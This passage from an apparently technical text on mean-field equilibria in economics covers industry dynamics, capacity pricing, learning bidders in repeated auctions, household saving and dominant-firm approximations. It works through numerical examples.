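| Assumed model | Predicted share at top | Investment at bottom | Investment at top | Actual share at top | Actual profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.5% | 1.57 | 0.68 | 70.5% | 0.906 |
| δ = 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 77.3% | 1.71 | 0.35 | 66.6% | 0.919 |
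| θ = 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 72.4% | 1.72 | 0.78 | 72.4% | 0.896 |

Underestimating depreciation changes the predicted share by only 7 points but roughly halves the predicted investment of top firms, because they see little need to defend their position. An analyst who compared only the two distributions would miss most of the error in the investment rule.

The error in θ is harder to detect. Customers' tastes affect revenue but not how quality changes, so if firms act on the wrong θ, the industry still ends up with exactly the predicted share of top firms. The mistake shows up only in revenue, with bottom firms earning 0.58 per period instead of the predicted 0.52.

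Profits are highest when firms underestimate depreciation and therefore invest too little. Total revenue is fixed in this model, so investment only moves customers from one firm to another. Investing less saves the firms money as a group, but their customers get worse products.

### Knowing the direction but not the size

Light and Weintraub show that one can often predict which way such an industry moves without solving for the equilibrium. They build on the uniqueness theorem described earlier, in which a higher-ranked population makes each player less likely to move up. If a parameter change makes every firm more likely to reach high states when the rest of the industry stays fixed, the equilibrium population can't fall in the ranking.

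Competition can shrink the effect of cheaper investment on average quality but can't reverse it. If investment became cheaper and the industry settled at a lower average quality, each firm would have two reasons to invest more: cheaper investment and weaker rivals. The extra investment would raise average quality, which contradicts the assumption that it fell.

For their quality and capacity models, Light and Weintraub derive three results:

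- A higher cost of investment lowers the equilibrium.
- So does any change that reduces what a firm gains from a higher state, such as a higher production cost in the quality model.
- A higher discount factor raises the equilibrium, provided that profit rises with the firm's state.

These results require profit to be continuous overall, and both concave and smooth in the firm's own state. A firm's gain from a higher state must shrink as its rivals' states rise. Investment must have smoothly diminishing returns, and some improvement must occur even without it. Depreciation must outweigh the best possible random shock so that firms can't grow without limit.

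In the two-rung industry, halving the cost of investment from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share of top firms from 70.5% to 78.7%. The general argument gives the direction of this change, but finding its size, about 8 percentage points, requires solving the model. For costs between these two, the share lies between 70.5% and 78.7%.

Depreciation is not on the list because faster depreciation pushes firms down but can also make them invest more to stay up. In the example, top firms invest almost twice as much when δ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but the share of firms at the top still falls.

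The effect of the taste parameter θ can be ambiguous too. With two rungs, a higher θ always makes the top more attractive. On a long ladder, it can give a firm that is far behind less reason to invest, because customers who care more about quality mostly reward firms that already have it. For example, if a firm is at quality 0, all its rivals are at 99 and average revenue is 1, a small improvement earns the firm about 0.05 per unit of quality when θ = 0.5, but only 0.038 when θ = 0.6. The theorem then no longer settles the direction of the effect.

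The capacity model ranks equilibria by average capacity, so a higher equilibrium means more total capacity, but there could still be fewer very large firms. Light and Weintraub prove similar results for advertising and online reputation. In the advertising model, a higher product price raises the equilibrium. In the reputation model, a platform that makes it cheaper for sellers to earn good reviews, for instance by helping with deliveries, raises their average standing.

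### Capacity, prices and uncertain demand

The capacity model can describe how prices form in a commodity or electricity market if producers always run at full capacity. Each firm takes the price as given, and the price settles at the level where buyers purchase everything produced.

In a constructed example, the price is 100 − Q when average capacity is Q. Capacity wears out by 10% per period, β is 0.9, and adding i units costs 25i². A new unit starts earning the price P next period and then wears out gradually, so it is worth 0.9P/0.19 today. Firms therefore add 0.0947P units per period. Capacity stays constant when additions replace the 10% that wears out, so Q = 0.947P and the equilibrium price is 51.4.

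Suppose firms are wrong about the highest price that any buyer would pay, which is 100.

| Highest price firms plan for | Price they expect | Capacity | Actual price | Profit compared with correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 56.2 | +4.0% |
| 100 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 0 |
| 110 | 56.5 | 53.5 | 46.5 | −7.1% |

Overestimating demand by 10 raises the equilibrium price by only 5.1, because the extra capacity holds the price down. But if firms build capacity for the overestimated demand, the actual price is 10 below their forecast.

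The first row also shows that if firms know only that the figure is between 90 and 110 and plan for the worst case, buyers pay 9% more than they would if firms knew the true demand. The firms' joint profit rises because their caution restricts output much as a cartel would. No firm intends this, and a firm that knew the true demand would build more. Wang's existence theorem for robust equilibria doesn't cover this kind of caution, because its uncertainty sets contain laws of motion, not demand curves.

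Real commodity and electricity prices also swing with shocks that hit every producer at once, such as a cold winter, and a stationary equilibrium can't describe these swings. In *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010) extend their method by letting a firm's strategy depend on these common shocks. They also note that some economists study commodity storage without modelling differences among firms, which makes the problem much smaller.

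### Bidders who are still learning

Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan (2014), in *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning*, study bidders who may not know at first what an item is worth, such as advertisers buying space next to search results. The bidders compete for identical items in a long sequence of second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's state is a belief about the item's value, which the bidder updates after winning. In equilibrium, each bidder responds to a fixed distribution of rivals' bids, and this distribution must match the bids that the bidders' changing beliefs produce.

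If a bidder already knows the value, the best bid in a second-price auction is the value itself. A bidder who is still learning should bid more, because winning also helps with later bids. Suppose an item is worth either 1 or 0 to a new bidder, with equal probability, and winning once reveals which. The highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and β = 0.9. A bidder who knows the value is 1 gains 0.5 per auction on average, or 5 in total. Let V be the total expected gain of a bidder who doesn't know. The best bid b is the expected value of the item plus the value of learning now instead of later:

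b = 0.5 + 0.9(2.5 − V), where V = 5b².

The solution is b ≈ 0.68. An analyst who ignored learning would predict a bid of 0.5.

A reserve price, the lowest price at which the item can be sold, can raise bids by making waiting less valuable. Without a reserve, new bidders bid 0.68 and can wait for an auction in which winning is cheap. A reserve of 0.7 rules out such auctions, so if rivals' bids stay the same, new bidders raise their bids to 0.82 and are not excluded.

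Iyer and colleagues prove that standard auction formats yield the same revenue in their mean-field setting, and also study the best reserve price. A seller who misunderstands how bidders learn therefore risks more when choosing the reserve than when choosing among these formats. Their model draws each bidder's value and initial belief independently of the rest of the market. A recession that made every click less valuable would violate this assumption, since bidders could then learn about their own values from rivals' bids.

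### Household saving

In macroeconomics, a standard model by Rao Aiyagari has the same structure. Households differ in their savings and labour productivity, and productivity changes at random. They can't insure against low income, so they save partly as a buffer. Firms use total savings K as capital, and if output per worker is f(K), competition among firms sets the return on savings and the wage at

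R = 1 + f′(K) − δ and w = f(K) − K f′(K),

where δ is now the depreciation rate of capital. Each household takes R and w as given. In equilibrium, households' decisions must add up to the K that produces these prices.

Light and Weintraub treat this model as a mean-field game and show that the equilibrium is unique if, among other conditions, households save less when total savings are higher. More capital lowers the return, which makes saving less rewarding, but households may instead save more to make up for the lower return. An earlier result by Light rules out this increase in saving when households' relative risk aversion is constant and at most 1, and firms can substitute easily enough between capital and labour. For more risk-averse households, this argument doesn't rule out multiple equilibria.

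An analyst who assumes the wrong depreciation rate can still forecast the return on savings correctly while getting the wage wrong. Without income risk, total savings are constant only if R = 1/β. With β = 0.96, f(K) = K^0.36 and depreciation of 8%, capital K is 5.45. An analyst who assumed depreciation of 6% would predict 7.21, which is 32% too high. The wage forecast would be 11% too high, but the return forecast of 4.2% would be right, because the return depends only on households' patience, β, much as the travel time in the bridge example depended only on the ring road. With income risk, households' saving also depends on how large a buffer they want, and an error in depreciation can make the return forecast wrong too.

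### When a few firms are large

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) points out that many industries consist of a few leading firms and many small ones. In such an industry, a rival that ignores a leader's current state may plan badly, even if its model of costs and demand is perfect.

Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics*, give a "light-tail" condition that specifies how rare very large firms must be for oblivious strategies to work well. In the quality model, the effect of a firm with quality x on its rivals grows like x^θ. If θ is below 1, the condition holds whenever average quality stays bounded in markets of every size. The condition still allows quite unequal industries, such as those where quality is log-normally distributed.

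In the quality model, the decreasing returns that Adlakha and colleagues require amount to θ < 1, which also guarantees that a stationary equilibrium exists. If θ is 1 or more, firms may keep growing and there may be no such equilibrium. When firms also learn from better rivals, Adlakha and colleagues need a limit on the strength γ of these spillovers:

γ < δ/((1 − δ)αζ),

where ζ is the largest weight that any rival has in the spillover. With α = ζ = 1, the limit is 0.43 if δ = 0.3 but only 0.25 if δ = 0.2. An analyst who estimates γ = 0.35 and overestimates depreciation could therefore wrongly conclude that the theorem applies. Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that the industry will become concentrated, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

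The number of firms needed depends on the industry. In their numerical experiments, Weintraub and colleagues bound how much a firm could gain by tracking all its rivals. If customers care little about quality, the bound falls to 2% of the firm's value with about 250 firms. If they care more, it takes about 700. Much of the bound comes from random entry, which makes the number of firms fluctuate. When the number of firms is fixed, the bound is below 0.5% with five firms if customers care little about quality, and 2% with 20 firms if they care more.

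These bounds are often 10 to 20 times the actual gain. But a small gain doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. In one four-firm industry, a firm could gain at most 0.3% by tracking its rivals, yet average investment was 0.133 in the oblivious equilibrium, 21% below the 0.168 in the exact one. Consumer surplus differed by only 3%.

Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub (2015), in *Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries*, propose a compromise for more concentrated markets. Every firm tracks its own state and the states of a few "dominant" firms. For the rest, it uses a long-run average that depends on what the dominant firms are doing. The problem grows with the number of dominant firms but not with the total number of firms.

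They tested this on two invented industries with eight firms. In the first, a quality model where the largest firm had at most about 30% of the market, the ordinary oblivious equilibrium typically gave consumer and producer surplus within 1–2% of the exact values. The second was designed as a worst case, with one firm sometimes close to a monopoly, and the errors reached almost 40%. Tracking three dominant firms reduced these errors to 5% or less at low and medium depreciation rates. The method did less well at a very high rate, where small firms often overtook the leaders, but Benkard and colleagues consider such turnover unrealistic.

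Labelling a firm dominant also makes it invest more in the model than an otherwise identical firm without the label, because rivals watch it and it can discourage them by investing. In the simulations, firms with this label were almost always large and the others almost always small. The label is fixed, so an analyst who gives it to the wrong firm would predict the wrong leader for as long as the model runs. Benkard and colleagues recommend the method for horizons of a few decades at most, and mention an alternative by Ifrach and Weintraub in which small firms can become dominant.

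A stronger test uses a model of the American ready-mix concrete industry, which Allan Collard-Wexler estimated from census data. Firms choose whether to be small, medium, large or out of the market, and a typical market in the test has between four and five firms. Even so, every statistic in the oblivious equilibrium was within 6% of its value in the exact equilibrium. The match was even closer with four dominant firms. The test compares two solutions of the same model, so it doesn't show how well either would predict real concrete markets.

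Computing the exact equilibrium takes months with ten firms, which is one reason the original model allows only three sizes. Computing the oblivious equilibrium takes seconds, so Benkard and colleagues could also solve the model with many more sizes, using interpolated costs because the census data were confidential. The three-size model had equal numbers of small and medium firms, but finer grids produced nearly twice as many medium firms as small ones because firms could grow in smaller steps. In this case, the coarse grid that made the exact solution possible distorted the size distribution more than ignoring rivals did.
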